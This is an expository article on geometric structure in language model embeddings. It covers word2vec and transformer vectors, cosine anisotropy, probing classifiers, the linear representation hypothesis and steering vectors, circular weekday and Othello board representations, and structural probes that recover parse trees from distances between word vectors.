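# Geometric structure in language model embeddings: syntax, facts, social bias, and what probing shows

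## Word vectors, layers and probes

Language models are programs that learn from large amounts of text to predict missing or upcoming words. Each word enters the model as an embedding, which is a vector, or ordered list of numbers, with several hundred or several thousand entries. A list of n numbers also fixes a point in n-dimensional space, so researchers can measure the distance and direction from one word to another. Since about 2013, they have found approximate parse trees in the distances between vectors, facts such as which city is the capital of which country in simple maps from one vector to another, and gender stereotypes along particular directions.

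Much of this evidence comes from probes, small models that researchers train to predict a property, such as a word's part of speech, from embeddings that a language model has already computed. In *The Grammar of Transformers*, Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda (2026) reviewed 337 articles on syntax alone and found that 30% of the results concerned one model, Google's BERT, released in 2018. They also found that probing had declined since 2022, possibly because researchers had become more aware of its limits.

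### From words to vectors

The simplest way to give words vectors is a table with one row per word. The best-known recipe for filling in the table is word2vec, which Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013), in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, made cheap enough to learn from 1.6 billion words in under a day. Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, then refined a variant called skip-gram. Every word w gets two vectors, v(w) and u(w), which start out as random numbers. The program runs through a text and, at each word w, uses v(w) to predict the words a few places to either side. It gives a word o this probability of being a neighbour:

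p(o | w) = exp(u(o) · v(w)) / Σ exp(u(x) · v(w))

The raised dot is the dot product, which means multiplying two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results. The sum in the formula runs over every word x in the vocabulary, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Training adjusts all the vectors to raise the average logarithm of p for the neighbours that actually occur. With a vocabulary of 692,000 words, the sum takes a lot of computation, so Mikolov and colleagues mostly replaced it with the easier problem of telling the true neighbour from a handful of words picked at random.

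The program is given no definitions, but "coffee" and "tea" both appear near "cup" and "drink", so they must yield similar predictions. They do if v(coffee) and v(tea) are nearly the same vector. The vectors also allow a kind of arithmetic, in which Madrid minus Spain plus France is closest to Paris. The finished table, typically with 300 numbers per word, is a set of static embeddings. GloVe is another widely used set.

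A static embedding gives "run" the same vector whether someone goes for a run or runs a company. A contextual embedding removes this limitation. The blog post *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes* describes a static embedding as a function from a word to a vector, and a contextual embedding as a function from a sequence of words to a sequence of vectors, one for each word. An early and influential example was ELMo, which Peters, Neumann and colleagues presented in *Deep contextualized word representations* (2018). ELMo combines a network that reads the sentence forwards with one that reads it backwards, and it produces three vectors for each word. One ignores context, and the other two, from successive layers, depend on the entire sentence.

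BERT, GPT-2 and most large language models since are transformers. A transformer splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks each one up in a table, much as word2vec would; BERT and GPT-2 also add a vector for the token's position. That gives layer 0. Each later layer rewrites every token's vector in two steps:

1. Self-attention computes, for each token, a weighted average over transformed copies of the vectors of other tokens and its own. The weights depend on dot products between the tokens. The layer adds this average to the vector already there.
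2. A small feed-forward network takes each token's vector by itself, computes a correction and adds that too.

The vector for "run" in "a long run" starts as the word's entry in the embedding table, and the layers then add information from "a" and "long". GPT-2 uses only earlier tokens for this, while BERT uses tokens on both sides. After the last layer, the model turns the resulting vector into a probability for every word in its vocabulary.

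One transformer in *Dissecting Contextual Word Embeddings* (2018) had six layers with 512 numbers per token for each reading direction. The base versions of BERT and GPT-2 have twelve layers with 768 numbers per token. Counting layer 0, BERT base therefore produces 130 vectors for a ten-token passage, so "the embedding" of a word is ambiguous unless the layer is specified.

### Measuring with vectors

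The geometry uses only a few operations, and two dimensions are enough to show them. The examples use the vectors a = (3, 4), b = (8, 6) and c = (−4, 3).

The dot product of a and b is 3×8 + 4×6 = 48. The length of a vector, written ‖a‖, is the square root of its dot product with itself, which gives 5 for a, 10 for b and 5 for c. Dividing the dot product by both lengths gives the cosine of the angle between the vectors, here 48 / (5×10) = 0.96. The cosine does not depend on the vectors' lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles (orthogonal vectors) and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. The Euclidean distance between two vectors is the length of their difference. Here a − b = (−5, −2), so the distance is √29, or about 5.39.

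A direction is a vector of length 1, for instance u = (0.6, 0.8). The dot product of a vector with u measures how far the vector extends along u, which is 5 for a, 9.6 for b and 0 for c. If u tracked how formal a word is, b would be the most formal of the three. The multiples of u form a line through the origin, which is a one-dimensional subspace. The projection of b onto this line is 9.6u = (5.76, 7.68). Similarly, in a space of 768 dimensions, the combinations of ten independent directions form a ten-dimensional subspace.

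A linear map turns each vector into a new one whose entries are weighted sums of the old entries. Let M halve the first entry and double the second. Then a goes to (1.5, 8), b to (4, 12) and c to (−2, 6).

| Pair | Dot product | Cosine | Distance | Distance after M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, b | 48 | 0.96 | 5.39 | 4.72 |
| a, c | 0 | 0 | 7.07 | 4.03 |
| b, c | −14 | −0.28 | 12.37 | 8.49 |

The map changes a's nearest neighbour from b to c. A well-chosen linear map can thus bring out an arrangement that is not apparent from the raw distances, which is why researchers use such maps as probes. For the same reason, a critic may ask how much of the arrangement came from the map.

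### Why raw cosines mislead

Two random vectors in 768 dimensions are almost always close to orthogonal, whereas two random arrows on a flat page often point roughly the same way. If both vectors have length 1, we can rotate the axes so that the first is (1, 0, 0, …, 0). Its cosine with the second vector is then the second vector's first entry. The d squared entries of the second vector add up to 1, and a random direction favors no axis, so each squared entry averages 1/d. The first entry is as likely to be negative as positive, so it averages 0, and its typical size is 1/√d, which is 0.71 for d = 2, 0.058 for d = 300 and 0.036 for d = 768. In 768 dimensions, nearly all random pairs have cosines between −0.11 and 0.11, which puts them within about six degrees of a right angle. Even among 10,000 random vectors, which make about 50 million pairs, the largest cosine would be only about 0.2,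 so the space can hold many thousands of nearly orthogonal directions, although at most 768 can be exactly orthogonal to one another.

By this standard, a cosine of 0.5 between two words would be overwhelming evidence of a connection. This reasoning more or less holds for static embeddings. *All Bark and No Bite* (Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021) found that random pairs average a little over 0.1 in word2vec and GloVe. The reasoning fails for contextual embeddings. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) measured the average cosine between randomly chosen words from different sentences in each layer of ELMo, BERT and GPT-2. The average would be 0 if the vectors pointed evenly in all directions. In GPT-2 it was about 0.6 in layers 2 through 8 and then rose until, in the last layer, any two words had a cosine of almost 1. This is usually called anisotropy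 and pictured as a narrow cone containing all the vectors.

A component that all the vectors share is enough to produce the cone. Add (30, 40) to each of a, b and c. The distances between them do not change at all, but the cosines go from 0.96, 0 and −0.28 to 0.999, 0.995 and 0.989. In high dimensions one can say how large the effect is. *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant* (2026) models each token's vector as μ + σε, where μ is the same for every token and ε is random noise with variance 1 in each dimension. The noise parts of two tokens are nearly orthogonal to each other and to μ, so the dot product comes to about ‖μ‖² and each squared length to about ‖μ‖² + σ²d. The cosine is then roughly

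‖μ‖² / (‖μ‖² + σ²d)

If μ is three times as long as the typical noise part, unrelated tokens have a cosine of 0.9, and if it is ten times as long, they have a cosine of 0.99. Averaging the tokens of a sentence into one vector raises the cosine between unrelated sentences further, because the noise partly cancels while μ stays. Long sentences therefore have more similar vectors than short ones, whatever they are about.

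The problem persists in newer models. In *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026) measured 21 models from five families and found average cosines between random vectors from 0.86 to 0.99. The problem also occurs outside transformers. *Lost in State Space* (2026) reports that the final-state vectors of Mamba, which is not a transformer, have an average cosine of 0.9999 across ten sentences on unrelated topics such as cats, quantum mechanics and pizza. The growth with depth that Ethayarajh saw is less universal. *Learning to Look at the Other Side* (2025) reports that in Llama models the average cosine jumps at the second layer and then falls.

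Without a baseline, cosine similarity can lead to the wrong conclusion about how much a model adjusts a word to its context. Suppose the vectors of "dog" in different sentences have an average cosine of 0.95. If random words average 0, the model barely adjusts "dog" to its context. If random words average 0.99, two occurrences of "dog" are less alike than two unrelated words, and the model adjusts it a great deal. Ethayarajh therefore subtracted each layer's random-pair average before making comparisons. After a similar correction, a single fixed vector could explain less than 5% of the variance in a word's contextual embeddings, on average, in every layer of all three models. The most variable words included "the", "of" and "to", which have few if any distinct senses, so the variation seems to come from the variety of contexts a word appears in rather than from the number of dictionary meanings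 it has.

Subtracting a baseline may not be enough, however. Timkey and van Schijndel calculated how much each dimension contributes to the cosine and found that between one and five dimensions account for most of it. In the last layer of XLNet, a transformer from 2019, one entry out of 768 averages 180 while the rest average close to 0. When they dropped that entry, the new cosines explained only 3% of the variance in the old ones. Yet fixing such entries at zero inside XLNet or GPT-2 hardly changed the models' predictions, so the cosines had mostly reflected dimensions with little effect on the model's output. They also reran Ethayarajh's analyses without these dimensions and found the results extremely sensitive to them. They propose standardising each dimension by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, which brought the cosines closer to human judgments of word similarity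 in almost every layer they tested.

Strictly, isotropy concerns how evenly variance is spread over the dimensions. Shifting the mean changes every cosine but not this spread, a distinction that *The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations* (2026) takes from earlier work. *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) measures the shared part of the vectors more directly, dividing the length of the average vector by the average length of the vectors. This ratio is 0.74 for a, b and c, and 0.998 after the shift by (30, 40). A model can be highly anisotropic and still perform well. Qwen3 and SmolLM3, the two families that did best in Holmström and colleagues' tests of transfer between languages, were also the most anisotropic.

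### How to build a probe

A probe compares embeddings with labels that people supply, rather than with one another as cosines do. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, traces the practice to 2015, when two groups trained classifiers on static embeddings to predict grammatical and semantic properties, and describes its general form. A researcher runs text x through a model f, whose weights stay frozen, collects the vectors f_l(x) at some layer l, and attaches to each vector a label z, such as "noun" or "verb". The researcher then fits the probe g, a small classifier (or a regression if the property is a number), to predict z from f_l(x), and scores it on examples not used in the fitting.

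Here is the whole procedure in miniature, with invented two-dimensional embeddings. The training text is "the dog slept" and "she cut bread", and the labels are 1 for a noun and 0 for a verb:

- "dog" (3, 1), label 1
- "bread" (2, 0), label 1
- "slept" (0, 2), label 0
- "cut" (1, 3), label 0

The probe is a logistic regression. It computes a score s = w · h + k from an embedding h and turns it into a probability of "noun", 1 / (1 + exp(−s)). It starts with w = (0, 0) and k = 0, which gives every word a probability of 0.5. One step of training adds to w each embedding multiplied by its error, label minus probability. The error is +0.5 for the nouns and −0.5 for the verbs, so

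w = 0.5×(3, 1) + 0.5×(2, 0) − 0.5×(0, 2) − 0.5×(1, 3) = (2, −2)

The errors themselves add up to 0, so k stays at 0. The scores are now 4 for both nouns (noun probability 0.98) and −4 for both verbs (0.02), so the probe classifies all four training words correctly. Fitting has produced a direction, w, and the probe classifies a word as a noun if its projection onto w is positive.

The probe is then tested on four held-out words. "Run" in "a long run" has the embedding (2, 1), which gives a score of 2 and a probability of 0.88, so the probe correctly labels it a noun. "Run" in "they run home" has the embedding (1, 2) and a score of −2, so the probe correctly labels it a verb. With static embeddings, the two would share one vector, and any probe would get one of them wrong. In "the cut healed", the probe correctly labels "healed" at (0, 1) a verb, with a score of −2, but it also labels the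 noun "cut" at (1, 1.5) a verb, with a score of −1. Held-out accuracy is three out of four, compared with two out of four for always guessing "noun". "Cut" was a verb in the training text, so the probe may have partly memorised words instead of finding their parts of speech. Control tasks, which use arbitrary labels, test for this kind of memorisation.

A shared component that distorts cosines doesn't harm a probe like this. Adding μ to every embedding adds the same number, w · μ, to every score, and adjusting k can offset it. Probes can also find information in directions with very little variance. In several of Holmström and colleagues' models, two directions held 98% of the variance across many consecutive layers. A logistic-regression probe restricted to those two directions could not tell which of ten languages a text was in, while the same kind of probe given only the remaining directions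 was right 96 to 99% of the time.

A probe's score depends on the model, the layer, the labelled data and the probe together. The usual argument, as Graichen and colleagues state it, draws a conclusion about the layer alone: if a classifier can recover parts of speech from a layer, then the layer encodes parts of speech. *On the data requirements of probing* (2022) describes a probe as measuring how easy a property is to decode, and warns that a larger probe may learn the task by itself. *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes* argues for the method but concedes that probing answers only a proxy question, whether the information is there "in a manner extractable by my probe". The original model also takes no part in fitting the probe, so the score doesn't show whether the model's own predictions depend on the direction the probe found.

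## What it means for a concept to be a direction

In 2013, Mikolov, Yih and Zweig reported that the vector for "king", minus the vector for "man", plus the vector for "woman", lies close to the vector for "queen". The step from "man" to "woman" would then be roughly the same vector as the step from "king" to "queen", and that vector could reasonably be called the gender direction. The idea that language models represent concepts as directions is now called the linear representation hypothesis. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) counted 11 new papers that used the term in 2023 and 447 in 2025, and found that its meaning varies between papers.

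### The analogy test

An analogy has the form a : a* :: b : b*, as in man : woman :: king : queen. The standard method takes the first three words and returns the word x with the highest value of

cos(x, a* − a + b)

Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, applied this rule literally to word2vec embeddings, using a common set of analogies in 14 categories. The nearest word to a* − a + b was b in 93% of cases and a* in another 5%, so a sum like woman − man + king typically gives "king". Most studies still report high scores because they exclude a, a* and b as possible answers.

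Barring these words can produce a correct answer even if the two pairs have nothing in common. Take these invented embeddings:

- "debug" (4, 1) and "debugging" (4, 2)
- "scream" (1, 6) and "screaming" (2, 6)

The step from "debug" to "debugging" is (0, 1), which is perpendicular to the step from "scream" to "screaming", (1, 0). Adding (0, 1) to "scream" gives (1, 7), which has a cosine of 0.9997 with "scream", 0.98 with "screaming" and 0.57 with "debugging". The method excludes "scream" as an answer, so it returns "screaming". It would also return "screaming" if we subtracted (0, 1) instead of adding it, so the answer is correct only because "screaming" is close to "scream".

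Without the bar on returning input words, the method succeeds only if the steps are similar enough. Suppose all word vectors have length 1, and let o be a* − a and o′ be b* − b. Then b* beats b only if o · o′ is greater than half of ‖o′‖². If the two steps are equally long, their cosine must exceed 0.5, so the angle between them must be less than 60 degrees. *Analogies minus analogy test* (2020) identifies this as the central problem with the test: the steps are not similar enough for the arithmetic. They may still have something in common, since in 300 dimensions a cosine of 0.3 between two steps would be too low for the arithmetic to work but about five times the typical size for random vectors.

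Linzen measured how much of the score remains without the step. In a space trained with a window of five words on either side, the standard method got 60% of the analogies right, and simply returning b's nearest neighbour got about 24%. For plurals, the nearest neighbour was right 70% of the time, and subtracting the step instead of adding it was still right 45% of the time. The standard method beat these baselines in every category, so the steps carry some information, but for plurals the test mostly measures whether a plural such as "bananas" is near its singular.

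Linzen also ran the analogies backwards, which shouldn't affect accuracy if the same vector separates every pair. Accuracy fell from 69% to 17% for US cities and their states. A single vector can't connect every city to its state, since all the cities in Illinois would then need the same embedding. But accuracy also fell from 90% to 53% for common capitals, where each country has one capital.

Accuracy also depends heavily on the choice of analogies. GloVe got 75% on an early test but under 30% on BATS, a larger one, as Lee and colleagues recount. *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* (2025) reports that Rogers and colleagues found in 2017, as Linzen did, that the method finds the answer less often when the related words are less similar.

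### Offsets, probes and steering vectors

Even if the arithmetic worked perfectly, it would establish only one of the things people mean by a direction. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, separate three claims:

- Subspace: all word pairs that differ in a concept, such as man/woman and king/queen, differ by multiples of one vector.
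- Measurement: a linear probe can predict the value of the concept from an embedding.
- Intervention: adding a suitable vector to an embedding changes the concept in the model's output and leaves other concepts alone.

They relate the claims to one another at the point where a language model picks its next word. The last layer computes a vector λ(x) for the text x so far, each word y has a fixed output vector γ(y), and the probability of y is proportional to exp(λ(x) · γ(y)). It follows that

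log [p(queen | x) / p(king | x)] = λ(x) · (γ(queen) − γ(king))

If γ(queen) − γ(king) and all the other female-minus-male differences are positive multiples of one vector g, then the projection of λ(x) onto g gives the log odds for every such pair, up to a scale that depends on the pair. So the subspace claim implies the measurement claim, with g as the probe. A probe fitted to data could differ from g. For instance, if French texts were disproportionately about men, the fitted probe could also respond partly to whether a text is in French.

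Intervening on a concept generally takes a different vector from probing for it. Suppose the output vectors are "king" (0, 0), "queen" (1, 0), "King" (1, 1) and "Queen" (2, 1). The gender offset is g = (1, 0) and the capitalisation offset is c = (1, 1). Adding g to λ(x) raises the log odds of "queen" over "king" by g · g = 1, but it also raises the log odds of "King" over "king" by g · c = 1. Adding (1, −1) instead raises the first by 1 and leaves the second unchanged, so the best steering vector for gender is 45 degrees from the best probe, g.

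Park and colleagues unite the two by measuring angles with u · Mv, where M is a matrix, instead of the dot product u · v. They call this a causal inner product if it makes the offsets of any two concepts orthogonal when the concepts can vary independently, as gender and capitalisation can. (English-to-French and English-to-Russian can't, since a word has only one language to start from.) They prove that, for such an M and given enough independent concepts, Mg is the steering vector for g.

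To find M without listing every concept, the paper uses the inverse of the covariance matrix of the output vectors, taken over the whole vocabulary. For the four words above, the covariance matrix has rows (0.5, 0.25) and (0.25, 0.25), and its inverse has rows (4, −4) and (−4, 8). Multiplying g by the inverse gives (4, −4), which points the same way as (1, −1), as it should. This method assumes that a randomly drawn word's value on one concept is uncorrelated with its value on an independent concept. The assumption still leaves one free number per dimension, and the paper acknowledges that it has no principle for choosing these numbers.

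The ordinary dot product is no better justified, though. Training depends on the output vectors only through the products λ(x) · γ(y), so stretching all the output vectors along some axis and shrinking the λ vectors to match leaves every probability the same but changes the angles between concepts.

### What the Llama 2 experiments support

Park and colleagues tested this on Llama 2 7B with 27 concepts, 22 of them from BATS. For each word pair, they averaged the vector differences of the concept's other pairs and projected the pair's own difference onto that average. For every concept except the relation between a thing and its part, the projections were substantially larger than those of 100,000 random word pairs. A pair's difference can align with the average far more than chance without being close enough for the arithmetic to work, which makes the gap between this result and GloVe's score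 on BATS less surprising.

The offset between French and Spanish words also separated passages of French Wikipedia from Spanish ones, but the gender offset did not. In a steering test on the text "Long live the", adding increasing amounts of the gender vector to λ changed the most likely next word from "king" to "Queen" and then "queen". At the highest setting, "king" was no longer among the five most likely words, which were "queen", "Queen", "lady", "woman" and "women".

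Some of these results are close to guaranteed by the output formula once the word pairs line up. The evidence for the stronger claim, that the covariance recipe captures meaning, was that most independent concepts came out nearly orthogonal. But random directions are also nearly orthogonal, with a typical cosine of 1/64 in the 4,096 dimensions of Llama 2 7B. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* found the reported orthogonality practically everywhere, including where it should not occur. Lee and colleagues add that the covariance recipe can make random vectors nearly orthogonal, whether or not they stand for independent concepts.

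This objection also weakens the steering test, because a random direction would mostly leave capitalisation unchanged too. It doesn't weaken the finding that pairs within a concept have similar offsets, and it doesn't explain the exceptions to orthogonality, many of which make sense. For example, capitalisation overlaps with the English–French, French–German and German–Spanish offsets but not with French–Spanish, possibly because French and Spanish have similar rules for capital letters.

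The theorems cover only the last layer. Most probing and steering takes place in the middle of the network, where the link between the claims has to be tested empirically. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested steering on 36 datasets about a chat model's behaviour and personality. Steering worked more reliably on datasets where the differences between positive and negative examples pointed in similar directions, which is where the subspace claim held better.

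### All concepts or some?

The usual statement of the hypothesis, which Elhage and colleagues popularised in 2022, is that neural networks represent features of their input as directions. Lee and colleagues follow Smith (2024) in splitting it into a strong version, in which all features a network uses are directions, and a weak version, in which some are. One clear counterexample would refute the strong version, but the weak version is nearly impossible to refute because any counterexample could be a feature it doesn't cover.

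The days of the week and the months of the year are the best-known possible counterexamples to the idea that concepts are directions. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) finds them arranged in circles inside GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, and reports that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use the circles for calculations such as counting forward from a given day.

Suppose the days of the week are evenly spaced in order around a circle, with Monday at (1, 0). Tuesday and Sunday then have the same first coordinate, 0.62, so that coordinate alone can't be used to distinguish them. No single offset takes each day to the next, because the step from Thursday to Friday points almost the opposite way from the step from Monday to Tuesday, with a cosine of −0.90. Instead, a rotation takes each day to the next. A rotation is a linear map, and the circle lies in a two-dimensional subspace,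 so the days refute the strong version only if a "direction" must be one-dimensional. Each day also passes the measurement test, since a line across the circle can separate it from the other six.

The weekdays may also not form a true circle. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* reported that early times of day shift a weekday's vector towards the previous day and later times shift it towards the next, as if positions between days on the ring represented times of day. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, reproduced the shifts in Llama 3.1 8B but found them to be small. Clock times moved the vectors by at most 6.3 degrees, compared with 44 to 60 degrees between neighbouring days, and phrases such as "notably dusty" moved them about as much as clock times did. When they pushed the vector for "Wednesday" halfway to a neighbouring day, in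 sentences like "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", the model's predicted hour changed by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large push from late to early, along a direction outside the ring, changed it by 1.8 hours. Time of day had its own almost straight axis, at 88 degrees to the direction in which the days varied most.

Gupta and colleagues also moved the vector around the ring at constant speed near the start of the network. The output barely changed close to each day and changed quickly in between. Prompts that expressed doubt between two days moved the vector towards the centre of the ring, roughly in line with one of the two days, so they didn't fill the gaps. The results favour seven separate states that happen to lie in a circle. The evidence from sensitivity is weaker than the rest, because the output words for weekdays account for a substantial part of the pattern and low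 sensitivity may not reliably mark the states a model naturally occupies. One would also most expect gaps in a concept with only seven values.

Counting is a better test of a continuous curve. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in text of a fixed width, which requires it to track the number of characters since the last line break. A linear probe after layer 1 predicts this number with an R² of 0.985 (where 1 is perfect). But when they averaged the embeddings for each count from 1 to 150, the averages traced a twisting curve, and capturing 95% of its variance took six dimensions. A linear probe can therefore predict the count accurately even though the embeddings don't lie along a single direction, just as you can identify a step on a spiral staircase from its height even though the steps don't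 lie on a straight line.

They give two reasons why a straight line wouldn't work. To keep 150 counts distinguishable along a straight line, the vectors for high counts would have to be far longer than those for low counts, which transformers handle badly. The model also has to compare the count with the width of the line of text. If both were single numbers, a dot product would multiply them, and the result would keep growing instead of peaking when the two are close. On a curve, an attention head can rotate one set of vectors so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width. In the residual stream, the running vector to which each layer adds its output, matching counts and widths have a cosine of at most about 0.25. After the head's rotation, the best match is nearly 1, at the point where the line of text is almost full. Replacing only the six-dimensional part of the embedding with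 the one for another count changed where the model put the line break, so the curve affects the output.

### Black or white, mine or yours

A low score for a linear probe can also be misleading. In Othello, two players place black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) describes a small transformer trained to predict legal next moves using only lists of moves. Non-linear probes recovered the state of the board from its embeddings with high accuracy, but linear probes did poorly, which suggested that the model stored the board non-linearly.

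*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) changed only the labels for each board square, from black, white or empty to mine, yours or empty, from the point of view of the player to move. Lee and colleagues reported that linear probes were 62–75% accurate with the old labels and 99% accurate with the new ones. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found that accuracy with the new labels rises from 90.8% to 99.5% through the network. Vector arithmetic on these directions also changed the model's behaviour as expected.

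The labels matter so much because a disc's colour depends on both whose disc it is and whose turn it is. Let m be 1 if a disc belongs to the player to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let t be 1 if black is to move and −1 if white is. The disc is black exactly when m × t = 1. A non-linear probe can multiply m by t, but a linear probe can only add multiples of them, and no such sum gives the right answer in all four cases. The relative labels are also more natural for this task, because the rules for legal moves depend on whose disc is whose and are the same for both colours.

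*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) extends the experiment to seven language models, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, and reports that all seven learned the layout of the board, with similar features.

The Othello case supports the hypothesis, since a feature that seemed non-linear turned out to be linear. It also makes the hypothesis harder to test, because when a probe fails, the researcher may simply not have found the right labels yet.

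### Making the claim testable

Lee and colleagues conclude that "is the linear representation hypothesis true?" is not a well-defined question. One has to name a model M, a layer l, a feature f and a dataset D. They then define f as linearly represented if there are a matrix W and a vector b such that, on average over D,

loss(W · emb(x) + b, f(x)) ≤ ε

where emb(x) is the embedding of input x at layer l and ε is a tolerance fixed in advance. In Othello, the same model, layer and games can satisfy this for "mine or yours" and fail it for "black or white", and there is no contradiction. A separate condition covers use: changing the embedding must change the output in the corresponding way.

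The definition makes the claim falsifiable, but it only partly constrains the geometry. Claude's representation of character count satisfies the condition within any reasonable tolerance, even though the counts lie on a curve. The definition requires that a linear map can recover the concept's value, which is possible with many different shapes.

The survey also leaves unexplained a mismatch between theory and experiment. The theory is mostly about the last layer, but experiments tend to find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers, and several of the known curved representations are from the last layer.

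Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, think the hypothesis also lacks a statement of which representations count as the same. A group action here is a set of allowed changes of coordinates. If we apply an invertible matrix A to every embedding, an offset v becomes Av, while a probe w must become the inverse transpose of A times w to give the same readings. For example, let v and w both be (1, 1), and let A double the first entry and halve the second. The offset becomes (2, 0.5) and the probe (0.5, 2). Their dot product is still 2, so the probe's response to the offset is unchanged, but their cosine falls from 1 to 0.47.

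Whether the probe and the offset are "the same direction" therefore depends on which changes of coordinates are allowed. Any invertible linear map preserves shared offsets between word pairs and a probe's ability to decode a concept, but it may not preserve orthogonality between concepts. Rotations and uniform scaling preserve cosines, but scaling changes lengths. The disagreement over the causal inner product is then about which inner product to use when claiming that two concepts are orthogonal.

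Attention compares tokens through dot products between query and key vectors. In ordinary dot-product attention, one can multiply all the keys by any invertible matrix and adjust the queries to compensate without changing the function the model computes. Two copies of a model can therefore behave identically but have different cosines between the same two keys. Yao and colleagues accept that such a cosine is a fact about a particular copy, but they argue that to attribute it to anything more general, researchers would have to show that it stays the same across separate training runs, which they rarely do.

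## Parse trees as distances between word vectors

A direction can track a property of a single word, but grammar also relates words to one another. A dependency tree records these relations by linking each word to the word it depends on, called its head. In "the cat chased mice", "the" depends on "cat", while "cat" and "mice" depend on "chased" as its subject and object. "Chased" depends on nothing, so it is the root. The tree distance between two words is the number of links on the path between them. It is 1 for "cat" and "chased", 2 for "cat" and "mice", and 3 for "the" and "mice".

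In this short sentence, tree distance happens to match distance in the word order. The two differ in an example from *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, "The chef who ran to the store was out of food". "Store" and "was" are next to each other in the sentence but four links apart in the tree, since the path runs through "to", "ran" and "chef". "Chef" and "was" have five words between them but are only one link apart in the tree. The tree reflects that the chef is out of food, even though the sentence contains the words "the store was out of food".

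Two words in a parse tree are linked exactly when the distance between them is 1, so the distances between all pairs of words determine the links. Vectors with the right distances between them would therefore encode the whole tree, apart from the direction and type of each link.

### The structural probe

Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, looked for such distances in ELMo and BERT. Their structural probe is a matrix B that turns each word's embedding h into a shorter or equally long vector Bh. The predicted tree distance between words i and j is

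‖B(h_i − h_j)‖²

They fit B to sentences with known trees by minimising the total error

Σ (1/n²) Σ |d(i, j) − ‖B(h_i − h_j)‖²|

where d(i, j) is the true tree distance. The inner sum runs over all pairs of words in a sentence of n words, and the outer sum runs over the sentences. Dividing by n² keeps long sentences, which have many more pairs, from dominating. A single B has to work for every sentence.

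The matrix is necessary because an embedding contains much besides syntax. Suppose a model represents our sentence with these invented embeddings, in which the last entry has nothing to do with grammar:

- "the" (1, 0, 1, 3)
- "cat" (1, 0, 0, 0)
- "chased" (0, 0, 0, 0)
- "mice" (0, 1, 0, 3)

The squared distance from "the" to "mice" is 3, and from "the" to "cat" it is 10, so linking "the" to the nearer word would wrongly attach it to "mice". If B drops the last entry of each vector, the squared distances become 3 and 1, which are the correct tree distances. Fitting B is equivalent to choosing an inner product. Park and colleagues also chose one, with their matrix M, but here the labelled trees determine the choice.

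On real sentences, the predicted distances are not whole numbers, so linking the pairs of words at distance 1 won't recover the parse tree. Hewitt and Manning instead compute a minimum spanning tree, which connects all the words with the smallest possible total distance. One way to find it is to link the closest pair of words, then the next closest, and so on, skipping any link that would close a loop. The undirected unlabelled attachment score (UUAS) is the share of links in the true parse tree that this tree also contains.

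A second probe uses its own matrix, B, to predict a word's depth in the tree. It fits ‖Bh‖² to the number of links between the word and the root, so the root should have the shortest vector after multiplication by B. Depth also gives the direction of each link, since the deeper of two linked words is the dependent.

Both probes transform each word separately, which makes it hard for them to compute the tree on their own. In *Probing BERT in Hyperbolic Spaces*, Chen, Fu and colleagues (2021) tested the effect of removing this restriction. They fitted one probe to distance and depth together, using ELMo's layer 0, where a word's vector doesn't depend on the sentence, and the UUAS was 20.1. It rose to 68.4 when they added a small recurrent network that processes the whole sentence before the distances are computed. The embeddings were the same, so the added network must have learned to parse.

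### Why squared distance

Ordinary Euclidean distances can't match the distances in most trees. In "cats often chase mice", the verb has three dependents, each one link from "chase" and two links from the others. For Euclidean distances to match these, "chase" must lie exactly halfway between "cats" and "mice" on a straight line, and also exactly halfway between "cats" and "often". This puts "mice" and "often" at the same point, so the distance between them is 0 instead of 2. Adding dimensions doesn't help. Coenen, Reif and colleagues (2019), in *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT*, conclude from this argument that only trees without branches can keep their distances in Euclidean space.

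Squared distances avoid the problem because of Pythagoras' theorem. If you walk one unit east, one unit north and one unit up, your squared distance from the start is 3. Coenen and colleagues use this to construct vectors for any tree. The root goes at the origin, and every other word goes one unit from its head, along an axis that no other word uses. For "the cat chased mice", this gives

- "chased" (0, 0, 0)
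- "cat" (1, 0, 0), one step from "chased" along the first axis
- "mice" (0, 1, 0), one step from "chased" along the second
- "the" (1, 0, 1), one step from "cat" along the third

The difference between the vectors for "the" and "mice" is (1, −1, 1), whose squared length is 3, the tree distance between the words. In general, a path of m links consists of m unit steps at right angles to one another, so the squared distance between its ends is m. The squared length of each word's vector is the word's depth in the tree, which is 0 for "chased", 1 for "cat" and "mice", and 2 for "the". A sentence of n words needs n − 1 axes. Adding "often" as a third dependent of "chased" would add a fourth axis without conflicting with the existing distances.

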